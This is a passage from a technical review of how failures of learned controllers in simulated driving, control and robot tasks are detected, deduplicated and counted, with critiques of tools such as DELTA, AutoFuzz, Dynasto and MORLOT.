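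One remedy is to fix the random seed and compare single runs. Eniser and colleagues call a failure found this way a "seed-bug" if another controller could have succeeded with the same seed. A seed-bug doesn't prove that the controller made a bad choice. For example, moving to the left lane may be the safest decision overall and still lead to a crash under one seed.

The other remedy is to estimate the crash probability by running each test 50 times. In Lunar Lander, this check confirmed 98% of the seed-bugs. But 50 runs give only a rough estimate. Suppose the true crash probability is 10% in both versions of a test, and no controller could do better. The harder version will show fewer crashes about 43% of the time. Since the full oracle can try up to 500 harder versions, it will almost certainly report a bug that doesn't exist. Eniser and colleagues considered 50 runs reasonable after limited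 experiments, and left proper confidence limits for future work.

### A challenger trained on the controller's own runs

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs and compares the results. Kang and colleagues use a second controller to discard unfair crashes, while DELTA uses one to find runs that could have gone better. The first difficulty is getting a good second controller without repeating the original training, which can take weeks for a large system.

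He and colleagues reuse the records of a safety test. The fuzzer CureFuzz first tests the controller for two hours while DELTA saves every run. A training program then produces a second controller, the challenger, from these recordings alone. In the last stage, a fuzzer spends two more hours looking for starting states from which the challenger q earns more total reward R than the tested controller p:

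R(q) > R(p) + δ

Here δ is the smallest lead that counts, which He and colleagues set to zero. Their fuzzer favours starts that reach unfamiliar states, give the challenger a large lead or make the two controllers take different paths.

The experiments compared three training methods. BC copies the recorded actions, BCQ looks for better actions among those similar to the recorded ones, and CQL estimates low values for actions that rarely appear in the recordings. The table shows averages over five repetitions. In Acrobot, the controller swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. In Hopper it controls a one-legged robot, and in Walker2D a two-legged one.

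| Task | Mean reward, tested controller | Mean reward, BCQ challenger | Bugs found with BC | Bugs found with BCQ | Bugs found with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 79.4 | 105.6 | 84.4 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 1,243.2 | 3,752.0 | 2,144.0 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 2,900.0 | 5,450.0 | 4,811.0 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,231.8 | 1,738.8 | 875.0 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,251.4 | 1,543.2 | 778.6 |

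With BCQ as the challenger, DELTA found about 2,518 bugs per task. That was 50.2% more, on average, than the best of three older fuzzers that used the same challenger to judge runs.

These five tasks have no random events after the start, so a higher reward from the same state proves that the tested controller could have done better. Comparing it with a weak challenger can miss faults but cannot produce false alarms. In Acrobot, the BCQ challenger was slightly worse on average than the tested controller, yet it earned a higher reward from thousands of starting states.

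The proof shows that the controller could have done better, but not by how much. In MountainCar and Acrobot, each step subtracts one point, so another run that arrives just one step earlier is enough to count as a bug. The two controllers' mean rewards are close, which suggests that many of the margins were small. A larger δ would exclude the trivial ones.

The bug count also depends heavily on the challenger. In MountainCar, the BCQ challenger found three times as many bugs as the BC challenger in the same controller. The CQL challenger had the highest mean reward but found far fewer bugs than the BCQ challenger. A count of 3,752 is therefore hard to compare with a count from any other reference controller.

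A flawed reward can still cause false alarms. If the reward doesn't account for traffic lights, DELTA may report a bug in a controller that stopped at a red light.

The challenger learns only from the tested controller's runs, so it may have learned little about situations that never came up in the safety test. For this reason, He and colleagues treat the count as a lower limit and advise thorough safety testing first. They also argue that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the controller is close to optimal. This seems too strong, because a poorly trained challenger would also fail to win.

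For tasks with random events, DELTA runs both controllers five times from each start and reports a bug if a statistical test finds the challenger's rewards significantly higher (p < 0.05). In a version of Hopper with random gusts, it found 87.8 bugs, compared with 32.4 for the best older fuzzer. With five runs each, this test flags nearly 5% of starts even when the two controllers are equally good, so 2,000 starts would produce about 95 false alarms. Some of the 87.8 bugs are therefore likely to be false, but chance probably doesn't explain DELTA's lead, since the older fuzzers used the same test and would have had a similar share of false alarms.

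A repair experiment provides the best evidence that these bugs matter. He and colleagues trained each controller further on the runs that the challenger had won, then tested it again with CureFuzz. Safety failures fell in all five tasks, from 1,183.6 to 265.0 in Acrobot and from 154.4 to 106.2 in Hopper. Fixing inefficient behaviour seems to have removed dangerous behaviour too. A comparison with the same amount of extra training on ordinary runs would show how much of the improvement came from training on the runs that exposed bugs.

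### Detours that save time

Household robots can also succeed despite making poor decisions. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four learned controllers that search a simulated house for an object. They changed each test in ways that should never make the run shorter, then compared the number of steps whenever the robot succeeded in both versions.

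| Change to the test | Tests in which the changed run was shorter |
|---|---|
| The robot heads for a different object during the first quarter of the run | 33.6% |
| A very different action replaces the robot's choice halfway through | 20.3% |
| The robot's camera has a narrower view | 36.9% |
| The house has different materials or lighting | 37.0% |

In one test, a robot took 367 steps to find a toilet. With an extra stop on the way, it needed only 113.

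The first two changes leave the house and the starting point the same, so the robot could have taken the shorter run's route in the original test. This is also true of the other two changes if both versions allow the same movements. Wu and colleagues define a non-optimal decision as a successful run for which a better one exists, so these are real violations by their definition.

But taking a longer route isn't always a bad decision. An extra stop can't shorten the best route for a robot with a complete map, but it may reveal where the object is to a robot that has to explore. Wu and colleagues explain one of their examples this way, noting that the detour gave the robot a broader view of the house early on. A violation therefore shows that the run was inefficient, but it may not show that the robot chose badly given what it had seen.

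Chance is another possible explanation. If the length of a run varies randomly, a second run of an unchanged test will be shorter almost half the time. Wu and colleagues discuss the limits of testing only navigation, simplifying the physics and using steps as the only cost, but they don't discuss random variation.

Two of their results suggest that chance isn't the whole explanation. For one controller on short tasks, the detour shortened 67.2% of the runs, which is more than luck alone should produce. When they altered the controllers' internal weights at random, the run became shorter in only 2.2% or 3.2% of tests, depending on the method. That low rate would be surprising if run lengths varied a lot by chance, although the altered controllers may have been worse. Running every original test twice would give a direct estimate of how often the second run is shorter by luck.

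## Deciding whether two crashes are the same

DELTA found 3,752 bugs in one MountainCar controller, each a different starting state. That controller only decides which way to push a car, so most of the bugs are presumably repeats of a few mistakes. To report how many different mistakes there are, a tester needs a rule for when two crashes are the same. Researchers who fuzz ordinary software have used such rules for years, and some have measured how inaccurate the resulting counts are.

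### Duplicates in ordinary software

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees and colleagues, 2018) defines a bug by its fix. Two inputs that crash a program triggered the same bug if one small fix stops both crashes. This definition is sensible but of little use when the fuzzer finishes, because nobody has written the fixes yet, so fuzzers rely on shortcuts to decide which crashes are the same.

One shortcut is the stack hash. A program's call stack lists the functions in progress, most recent first. The fuzzer compares the top few entries, usually three to five, and treats two crashes as duplicates if those entries match. Suppose two functions, f and g, both call "format", which damages a piece of text. "format" passes the text to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. With three entries, the fuzzer correctly treats crashes through f and g as duplicates. With five, it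 counts the one bug as two, because the entries now include f and g. With only two, it would merge this bug with a separate bug in another function that calls "prepare".

AFL, a widely used fuzzer, identifies duplicate crashes by comparing coverage profiles, which record the jumps each run made between blocks of code. It counts a crash as unique if its profile includes a jump that was in no earlier crash's profile, or lacks a jump that was in all of them.

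Manès and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested the assumption behind stack hashing, that similar crashes come from similar bugs. That year, Klees and colleagues tested both stack hashing and the coverage rule on cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes the names of C++ functions. Its developers had already repaired most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions of the program, ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each, and noted which repair stopped which crash. Nine repairs accounted for nearly all of the crashes. The nine bugs they fixed were counted as 57,044 unique crashes under the coverage rule and 595 under stack hashes with three entries.

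Stack hashes also grouped different bugs together, with about 16% of the hashes appearing with more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared a hash with some other bug, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have missed that bug. The amount of overcounting varied between bugs, from 362 hashes for one bug to a single hash for another that had 568 inputs.

Miscounting on this scale can change a comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found far more unique crashes than AFL, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs, and that difference could be luck (p = 0.066). These results come from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs would give similar results. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), who built a benchmark of known bugs, also concluded that coverage profiles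 and stack hashes fail to identify the root causes of crashes. Such warnings have had limited effect. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, found a surprising disregard for existing evaluation guidelines.

*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of counting error in firmware, the software built into devices such as door locks and drones. Hardware can interrupt firmware at any moment. If an interrupt arrives slightly later, the program may have entered one more function, so the same bug leaves a different call stack and is counted twice. The paper also describes a program called Gateway, which had two separate bugs that wrote past the end of a block of memory. Both could damage the same stored address, and the program later crashed at the same instruction, so a rule based on the crash location counted the two bugs as one.

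Reading every crash by hand is also unreliable when there are too many. In the firmware of a door lock, one easily triggered bug caused about 1,600 crashes. Duong and colleagues found another bug among them that several earlier teams had missed, probably because there were so many crashes. Their solution is to write a small check for each of 313 known bugs and replay every saved input against these checks. Finding the cause of a bug typically took them 30 minutes to four hours, and writing the check took about 30 minutes more.

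### Why a controller has no faulty line

Comparing call stacks or coverage profiles doesn't work for distinguishing a learned controller's crashes. A typical neural network carries out the same multiplications and additions at every step, only with different numbers. Its call stack and coverage profile are therefore the same at the moment of impact as when it was driving well, and either comparison would count nearly all crashes as one.

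The definition by repair doesn't transfer well either, because engineers repair a learned controller by training it further, which changes many of its internal numbers at once. In *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021) used the findings of their fuzzer, AutoFuzz, to retrain a camera-based controller. They showed it how another program drove safely through 64 scenarios in which the controller had crashed while turning right behind a slowing car. Afterwards, the controller passed 82 of 100 other scenarios that it had previously failed. The definition by repair would count those 82 crashes as one bug, but the retraining may have corrected several weaknesses.

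Testers therefore count two crashes as the same if they look alike by some measure. But crashes that look alike can have different causes. AutoFuzz made Apollo, an industrial driving system, crash twice while turning left at a junction with traffic lights. In one crash, Apollo detected a crossing pedestrian too late. In the other, it detected an oncoming truck reliably but planned its speed badly. A rule based only on the car's manoeuvre would count these crashes as the same. Crashes with the same cause can also look different. A car that fails to detect pedestrians may hit one at noon and another on a rainy night, and a rule based on weather and lighting would count these as two failures.

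Zhong and colleagues would have preferred to define unique crashes by the fault inside the driving system. They considered this infeasible because their fuzzer cannot access the system's internals, and because dividing the blame for a crash among the system's parts is still an open problem. They also considered comparing only the details of the scene that mattered to the crash. A tester could look for these by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the car still crashes, but this takes too many simulations when there are dozens of details, and it misses details that matter only in combination.

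### Comparing the test cases

The loosest rule counts two crashes as different if anything about their test cases differs, including the random seed. If testers draw starting values from a continuous range, two test cases are almost never identical, so this rule removes practically no duplicates. Comparing trajectories instead doesn't help much. In CARLA, the same test case can produce a different run each time, so a tester could repeat one failing test ten times and record up to ten unique crashes.

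AutoFuzz requires a minimum difference. Each test case has m changeable fields, such as the weather, the colour of a car or the speed of a pedestrian. Two violations of the same type count as different if

(number of fields that differ) / m ≥ θ₁

A field with separate options, such as colour, differs if the two values are not identical. A numerical field differs if the gap between the two values is at least a fraction θ₂ of the field's range. The default settings are θ₁ = 10% and θ₂ = 50%. With these defaults, if a car's speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second, speeds of 3 and 4 count as the same, while 3 and 8 count as different.

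Zhong and colleagues rejected an earlier rule that required a clear difference in only one field, because moving a pedestrian who was far from the crash would then create a new violation. Their own rule requires clear differences in 10% of the fields, which is three fields in a scenario with 26. Changing three irrelevant fields would therefore still count one failure as two.

The two thresholds have a large effect on the count. The table shows how many unique violations three search methods found in 300 simulations. The two older methods are genetic searches, one guided by neural networks and one by a decision tree. (The paper labels the two percentages in the opposite order, but its stated defaults fit the reading below.)

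| Fields that must differ (θ₁) | Gap required in a numerical field (θ₂) | AutoFuzz | Neural-network search | Decision-tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 175 | 110 | 138 |
| 10% | 25% | 168 | 121 | 142 |
| 10% | 50% | 169 | 131 | 92 |
| 20% | 50% | 35 | 31 | 16 |
| 5% | 75% | 26 | 16 | 1 |
| 10% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AutoFuzz has the highest count until all three methods reach zero. The decision-tree search is second under the loosest setting, but the neural-network search overtakes it under the default. The table gives no spread for these counts, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

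A short calculation explains the sudden drop. If two values are drawn at random from the same range, they differ by at least a share θ₂ of it with probability

(1 − θ₂)²

The chance that two random values of a numerical field differ by at least the required gap is 56% for a gap of 25%, 25% for a gap of 50%, and 6% for a gap of 75%. In a scenario with 26 such fields, two random test cases would differ in 14.6, 6.5 or 1.6 fields on average. With θ₁ = 10%, they have to differ in at least three, which is easy at the first two settings and rare at the third. A new violation also has to differ this much from every violation already on the list. Zhong and colleagues confirm that their tool could no longer find any test case that met the condition. The zero in the last row is therefore a result of the rule, and the controller was as likely to crash as before.

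With the default setting, AutoFuzz found 575 unique violations of one controller in a single driving scenario, using 700 simulations. The controller is unlikely to have had 575 separate weaknesses. The count is more useful as a measure of how widely the crashes are spread over the range of test settings. Zhong and colleagues partly intend it this way, and compare it with the coverage that software testers try to maximise.

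The measure also favours methods that apply the same rule while they search. In one left-turn scenario, all the violations found by AutoFuzz and the neural-network search were unique, because both skip test cases that resemble earlier violations. For three methods without such a filter, between 10% and 42% of violations were unique. Those methods wasted simulations on near-copies, but a different definition of a copy would have given different percentages.

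### Comparing the last moments

A tester can also compare the crashes themselves. For Dynasto, the highway tester with one adversary car, Humeniuk and colleagues describe each crash by the relative position and speed of the two cars over the last eight steps before impact. With three numbers per step, this gives a list of 24. The distance between crashes x and y is

d(x, y) = √( (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₂₄ − y₂₄)² )

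If the distance is below a threshold, the crashes are duplicates. The researchers set the threshold using about 100 scenarios they had hand-picked as similar or distinct. They chose eight steps by trial.

Setting the threshold from labelled examples is better than picking a round number because it ties the threshold to human judgement. But the labellers judged whether crashes looked alike, so the threshold reflects their sense of similarity and may not separate crashes by cause.

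Lengthening the window can only increase the distance between two crashes, because every extra step adds terms to the sum. Suppose two crashes differ by 0.1 in every number and the threshold is 0.4. Over four steps the distance is 0.1 × √12, or about 0.35, so the crashes are duplicates. Over eight steps it is about 0.49, so they count as two unique crashes. A tester who lengthens the window without raising the threshold will report more unique crashes from the same recordings.

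A short window also leaves out how the danger began. A run in Dynasto can last 40 steps. If the car ahead brakes and the tested car hits it, the last eight steps may look the same whether the car ahead had been there all along or had cut in 12 steps earlier. If a controller handles ordinary following well but loses track of cars that cut in, this rule could hide that distinct weakness by grouping the resulting crashes with ordinary rear-end crashes.

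### The order of the list

Another problem with thresholds is that the number of crashes counted can depend on the order in which a tester checks them. Suppose three crashes have the values 0, 6 and 12 on a single scale, and two crashes are duplicates if they are less than 10 apart. The tester keeps each crash that is not a duplicate of one already kept. If the tester checks them in the order 0, 6, 12, two crashes are kept (0 and 12), but if the tester starts with 6, only that crash is kept.

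| Order | What happens | Unique crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 12 | Keep 0, discard 6, keep 12 | 2 |
| 6, 0, 12 | Keep 6, discard 0, discard 12 | 1 |

Neither count is wrong. Crash 6 is a duplicate of each of the other two crashes, but those two are not duplicates of each other, so the three don't divide neatly into groups of duplicates.

The problem becomes serious when each fuzzer processes its own crashes in the order it found them. Suppose fuzzer A finds 0 and 12, and fuzzer B finds 6, 0 and 12, in that order. B finds both of A's crashes and one more, yet A scores two and B scores one. AutoFuzz can produce this effect because it compares each new test case with the violations already recorded.

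AFL's coverage rule also depends on the order of the crashes. For example, one crash may make jump a, another jump b, and a third both. In that order, AFL counts two unique crashes, because the third makes no new jump and lacks no jump that the first two share. If the crash with both jumps comes second, AFL counts all three.

Some rules do not depend on order but bring in another arbitrary choice. A tester could link every pair of crashes less than 10 apart and count the connected groups. This gives one group for 0, 6 and 12 in any order, but also one group for 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 600, whose ends have little in common. Sorting 0, 6 and 12 into boxes 10 units wide gives two unique crashes if a box starts at 0 and three if a box starts at 1. The square metres of floor in the earlier warehouse robot example have the same weakness.

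The fairest way to compare fuzzers is probably to pool the crashes from all of them, group duplicates once, and count how many groups each fuzzer reached. The total is still somewhat arbitrary, but the groups are the same for every fuzzer.

### Sorting by hand

Some researchers watch the recordings and sort the crashes by hand. In *BehAVExplor*, Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023) tested Apollo on four driving tasks. They first separated the violations into collisions, illegal line crossings and failures to reach the destination, then sorted each type by the car's behaviour and the apparent reason. This gave 16 patterns. In one, Apollo treats a slow vehicle as parked and drives into it. In another, it overtakes on the oncoming side of the road although the neighbouring lane in its own direction is empty.

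Their fuzzer favours test cases in which the tested car behaves in new ways. To measure the effect, Cheng and colleagues also ran a version without this preference, which looked only for situations close to a violation. The figures for the left-turn task are averages over five runs of 12 hours:

| Method | Violations | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| BehAVExplor | 78.0 | 8.0 |
| BehAVExplor without the preference for new behaviour | 87.8 | 4.6 |
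| Random testing | 34.4 | 4.8 |

The version without the preference found the most violations but only a little over half as many patterns as the complete tool. Random testing found slightly more patterns than this version in all four tasks, with far fewer violations. A search that looks only for violations can evidently spend most of its time on the same few failures and still score well on a raw count.

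People sorting crashes by hand can use information that a formula leaves out, such as whether an overtaking car had a better lane available. Their categories are subjective, though. Cheng and colleagues list "no overtaking action" and "late lane changing" as separate patterns, but another team might merge them, because in both Apollo follows a slow vehicle for too long and fails to arrive on time. The reasons people give for a failure are also guesses unless someone checks them inside the driving system. If two people sorted the recordings independently, without knowing which fuzzer had produced each one, their disagreements would show how much the count depends on who does the sorting.

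### Grouping crashes automatically

Hand-sorting takes too long for thousands of crashes, so some testers let an algorithm form the groups. Dynasto's duplicate removal leaves about 200 failures for each of two controllers. Humeniuk and colleagues then turn every run into a sequence of event codes, one per step. Code 6 means that the adversary cuts in, 7 that it brakes ahead in the same lane, 0 that nothing notable happens, and 999 that the cars collide. The sequence

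0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999

describes an adversary that cuts in, starts braking three steps later and gets hit.

The researchers compare two sequences by their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. They link each failure to its most similar neighbours, with stronger links for smaller distances. They then use the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. The roughly 200 failures per controller fall into about 12 groups.

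Event codes leave out small differences in position that don't matter, but the edit distance between code sequences depends heavily on timing. Code 1 means that the tested car changes lane into a car beside it, and code 2 means that it cuts in ahead of the other car. These are different mistakes, and Humeniuk and colleagues describe them as separate patterns. Yet changing 0, 0, 0, 1, 999 to 0, 0, 0, 2, 999 takes one edit, the same as delaying the side collision by one step. Delaying it by ten steps takes ten edits. Deleting the uneventful steps (code 0) before comparing the sequences would reduce this effect.

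Linking each failure to more neighbours connects less similar failures, which tends to merge groups. The researchers chose the number of neighbours using about 100 scenarios that they had sorted by hand into seven groups. They preferred the Leiden algorithm partly because it puts every failure into a group, whereas some other methods leave many outliers for people to inspect. But a single strange crash may then join the nearest large group and not be counted separately. Rare failures can be separate faults. In cxxfilt, for example, one of the nine bugs had only two crashing inputs and another had only ten.

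The 12 groups can be combined further. After watching the recordings, Humeniuk and colleagues place the dominant patterns in two broad categories, unsafe sideways manoeuvres and a poor response to the car ahead. One could therefore honestly report the same failures as 200, 12 or two.

Counting groups of failures instead of individual failures can also shrink a method's lead. Dynasto's second stage uses a genetic algorithm to vary the starting positions and speeds. For one controller, this found 31% more failures than varying them at random. Across the two controllers, it found only about 10% more groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reporting both counts, as Kang and colleagues do with unique crashes and clusters, lets readers see such a change.

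### A cluster number chosen in advance

Another common approach is to compress the recordings before grouping them. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of numbers along which the recordings vary most, and describes each recording by its values on a few of these. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a commercial system for self-driving trucks.

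The system had no collisions in 2,000 random simulations of a cut-in. The researchers then trained an adversary to distort the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle was, which caused a collision in about 95% of runs. They compressed the distortions from 300 of these collisions and grouped them with K-means, which places a chosen number of centres as close to the data as possible. They report three failure modes.

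K-means requires the tester to choose the number of groups beforehand. It minimises the sum of squared distances from each crash to the nearest group centre, and this sum shrinks as the number of groups grows. For crashes at 0, 6 and 12, the sum is 72 with one group, 18 with two and 0 with three. Because the sum is always smallest when every crash is its own group, which is useless, the tester needs another way to choose the number. Warner and colleagues give no rule for their choice of three groups.

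Compression also loses information. The first three components captured only about 40% of the variation in the lengthwise distortion, so failures that differ in other respects could be grouped together.

As a useful check, the researchers reconstructed a typical distortion from each group and replayed it, and it caused a collision in every scenario they tried. The groups therefore describe dangerous distortions, but the check doesn't establish that there are three groups, since the typical distortions of two or six groups might have caused collisions too.

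The three modes may also reflect the adversary more than the truck. Warner and colleagues warn that this kind of adversary tends to settle on one pattern of attack. They describe a second search method as finding more varied failures, but it produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, and the grouping didn't include them.

### Grouping by cause

For engineers, it would be most useful to group crashes that need the same repair. Some tools look for a crash's cause by changing something and running the crash again. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tool, ROCAS, that replays an accident and checks whether changing certain parameters would have prevented it. A tester could then group the accidents that the same change prevents.

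Wang and colleagues work with Pylot, a driving system made of separate modules. Perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control steers along it. Their tool measures each module's error during the half-second before a collision. It attributes the collision to a module if only that module's error exceeded a tolerance.

Many crashes don't fit this scheme. When the researchers ran two older fuzzers on Pylot, they could assign 51 of 98 collisions from AV-Fuzzer to a single module, but only 75 of 265 from BehAVExplor. In most of the remaining collisions, several modules had made errors. A wider tolerance would remove blame from some modules and place it on others, and the half-second window leaves out any earlier mistake that made the collision unavoidable.

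To check the verdicts, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the blamed module with a correct one and ran the scenario again:

| Blamed module | Replacement | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | True positions of all objects | 89.2% |
| Prediction | Actual later paths of the other vehicles | 89.3% |
| Planning | Immediate braking | 100% |
| Control | Immediate braking | 100% |

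The results for perception and prediction are good evidence, because the replacement corrects only the suspected error. The results for planning and control are much weaker evidence, because immediate braking prevents many collisions whatever their cause. It might also have prevented the crashes blamed on perception. Rerunning those crashes with braking as the replacement would show whether this test can distinguish faults in different modules.

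Wang and colleagues also point out that correcting one module might prevent some of the crashes in which several modules failed. If a car notices a pedestrian late and is also driving too fast, either better perception or better planning could prevent the collision. The crash then belongs in two groups, so the counts for each cause add up to more than the total number of crashes.

This approach needs modules that a tester can replace. If the controller is a single neural network, a tester can still give it a clearer image or override its brakes, but these changes distinguish far fewer causes.

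### Checking the groups against planted faults

The most direct way to test a grouping rule is to apply it to crashes whose causes are already known. Software testers can do this because some benchmarks contain bugs that print an identifying message when an input triggers them. *FuzzerAid* (2022) tests its grouping method on a mixture of crashes from known bugs, with at most 250 from each.

None of the controller studies described here reports a comparable test. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned their rules on hand-labelled crashes, Cheng and colleagues relied on their own sorting, and Warner and colleagues replayed typical distortions. Zhong and colleagues varied their thresholds, which shows how much the count depends on them but not which thresholds are right.

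Wang and colleagues came closest to checking whether the tool identifies the right module as the cause of a failure. In a preliminary experiment, they took 100 scenarios that Pylot had handled normally and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. The largest errors caused failures in 19% of runs for perception, 45% for prediction and 31% for planning. The researchers knew which module they had disturbed in each failure, so they could have compared it with the module the tool identified. They instead used the experiment to show that module errors often cause no collision, and to help set their tolerances.

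Planting faults in a learned controller would not be difficult. A tester could add a small program that blocks the brakes whenever the car ahead is white, or that steers slightly left for a second after each lane change. The program would log each time it acts. After discarding the crashes that also happen without the program, the tester would know the cause of each remaining crash and could see how the grouping rule divides them.

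A test of a grouping rule should compare the groups themselves, as well as their number, with the true causes. Suppose two planted faults, A and B, cause ten crashes each, and the rule puts all ten A crashes and five of the B crashes in one group and the other five B crashes in a second. This gives the correct count of two failure modes even though the crashes are grouped wrongly. Only 65 of the 115 pairs of crashes that the rule puts together share a cause, and it separates 25 of the 90 pairs that share one.

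Planted faults have sharper boundaries than learned ones. A blocked brake either acted or it didn't, whereas a controller may get gradually worse at noticing pedestrians as the light fades, with no clear point where one weakness ends and another begins. A rule that does well on planted faults could therefore still do badly on learned ones. But there is little reason to trust a rule's count of subtler faults if it can't separate a blocked brake from a steering error.

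## How a change of oracle changes the results

If an oracle misses half of each testing method's crashes, every count falls but the ranking of the methods stays the same. The ranking can change when the oracle misses a larger share of one method's crashes than of another's. This can happen because the methods cause different kinds of crash, or because the testers unknowingly apply different rules to each method.

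### MORLOT's lead over random testing

MORLOT is a tool that tests a driving system by changing the scene while the car is moving. At each step it makes one small change, for example to the steering of the vehicle in front, the walking speed of a pedestrian or the thickness of the fog. It uses reinforcement learning to choose these changes, with a reward that grows as the tested car comes closer to breaking a requirement.

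In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) compared MORLOT with random testing and two search algorithms for testing TransFuser in CARLA. The car had to stay in its lane, arrive on time, obey traffic lights, and avoid hitting the vehicle in front, a pedestrian or fixed objects such as signs. Each method had ten four-hour sessions on each of three roads, which were a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. A method's score for a session was the share of the six requirements that it made the car break at least once.

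MORLOT scored significantly higher than the other methods on all three roads. Much of its lead came from collisions with the vehicle in front. MORLOT caused at least one such collision in 22 of its 30 sessions, while the other three methods caused none in 90 sessions combined. Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the vehicle in front well enough to cause one.

### Two oracles in one experiment

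Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random testing. In MORLOT's code they found a setting called "RL", which the instructions did not originally mention. The setting has to be on for MORLOT and off for random testing, but it is on by default. If a tester leaves it on for random testing, the program ignores CARLA's collision and lane sensors and judges the runs only by the distances between objects. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two positions of the setting, but the description of the method and the results both fit this reading.)

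The distance check counts a collision only if the distance reaches zero. Giamattei and colleagues found in the logs that most of the collisions registered by the sensors had a distance close to but above zero. If the smallest recorded gap is 3 centimetres, for example, the run passes the distance check even though the sensor has registered contact. MORLOT didn't have this problem, because its code sets the distance to the threshold value whenever a sensor registers a violation.

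The replication used 20 four-hour sessions for each method on each road. The table shows the average number of violations per session, and MORLOT's count divided by random testing's under each oracle.

| Road | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only | MORLOT's ratio, with sensors | MORLOT's ratio, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 | 0.99 | 3.6 |
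| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 | 1.07 | 3.0 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 5.0 |

When the oracle uses only distances, random testing appears to find between a fifth and a third as many violations as MORLOT. When it uses sensors, the two methods are within 7% of each other on every road, and a statistical test found no significant difference in the share of requirements broken. The distances-only results match those of the original study, which suggests that Haq and colleagues had left the setting on.

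The sensors and the distance check were used in separate sessions, so they were applied to different runs. But an oracle can't affect which tests are chosen next in random testing, so the gap between the two random columns almost certainly comes from a difference in detection.

A breakdown by requirement supports this. On the left turn, random testing recorded an average of 4.90 lane departures per session under either oracle, since the distance check works well for those. It recorded 9.20 collisions with the vehicle in front with sensors and none without them. So random testing easily caused these collisions, and the original explanation for the zeros was wrong. The two search algorithms also had zeros, and the same scoring may have hidden their collisions, but the replication did not include those algorithms.

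### A poor oracle applied evenly

The damage came mainly from using two oracles. Suppose a method causes n₁ violations of one kind, n₂ of another and so on, and the oracle detects a share d₁ of the first kind, d₂ of the second and so on. The method's count is

N = d₁n₁ + d₂n₂ + …

If two methods produce a similar mix of violations, and a poor oracle detects the same share of each type for both, it lowers both counts by a similar factor. In the original comparison, the shares differed between the methods.

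The replication's figures allow a rough estimate of how MORLOT would have scored under the distance check. In random testing, the distance check detected no collisions with the vehicle in front, no traffic-light violations, and 15% to 48% of the collisions with pedestrians, depending on the road. It detected lane departures and late arrivals about as well as the sensors did. At the same detection rates, MORLOT's averages would be about 1.7 on the straight road, 6.3 on the left turn and 1.0 on the right turn, compared with 1.7, 5.5 and 1.1 for random testing.

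The distance check would thus have missed most of the violations, but the methods would still have looked about equally good. This estimate assumes that MORLOT's collisions are as hard to detect as those of random testing. It also ignores that MORLOT learns from what the sensors register and would have behaved differently without them.

### Why MORLOT did no better than chance

Giamattei and colleagues give two reasons for MORLOT's results. The first is its learning method, Q-learning, which records in a table how well each action worked in each situation. These records help only if situations recur. MORLOT represents a situation with 19 numbers, including exact positions and speeds, so the same situation rarely occurred twice. The table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, and MORLOT could make little use of earlier results.

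The other reason is that MORLOT targets the unbroken requirement with the highest current reward. After it had broken the easier requirements, this was often the rule against hitting fixed objects, because the reward for that rule grows as the distance to an object shrinks. TransFuser never hit a fixed object in any session, so MORLOT spent the rest of its time on a requirement it couldn't break.

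The researchers then built an agent without these two problems. Its only aim was to cause a collision with the vehicle in front, and it used a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike. They compared it with random testing, this time with sensors for both. The new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. All three differences were statistically significant.

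The agent's reward explains the bad result on the left turn. The agent received a small reward at every step for keeping the vehicle in front close to the car TransFuser was driving, and a very large one for a collision. It learned to steer the vehicle in front towards TransFuser's car, which reduced the average distance but rarely led to a collision. Under random testing, the steering mostly cancelled out, so the vehicle in front went almost straight and hit an obstacle at the start of the bend, where TransFuser ran into it.

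A small distance was therefore a poor guide for the agent and a poor test for a collision. The results still show that reinforcement learning can beat random testing, but only for one kind of collision, one driving system and two of the three roads.

### Goal checks for robots that follow instructions

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) applied two oracles to the same runs in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, so their results show directly how much the verdicts depend on the oracle. They tested five learned controllers that use camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the apple", to move a simulated robot arm.

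One oracle was a goal check, which looks at the objects and decides whether the robot has done the task:

| Task | The run passes if |
|---|---|
| Pick up | the robot holds the object at least 2 centimetres above its starting height for five frames in a row |
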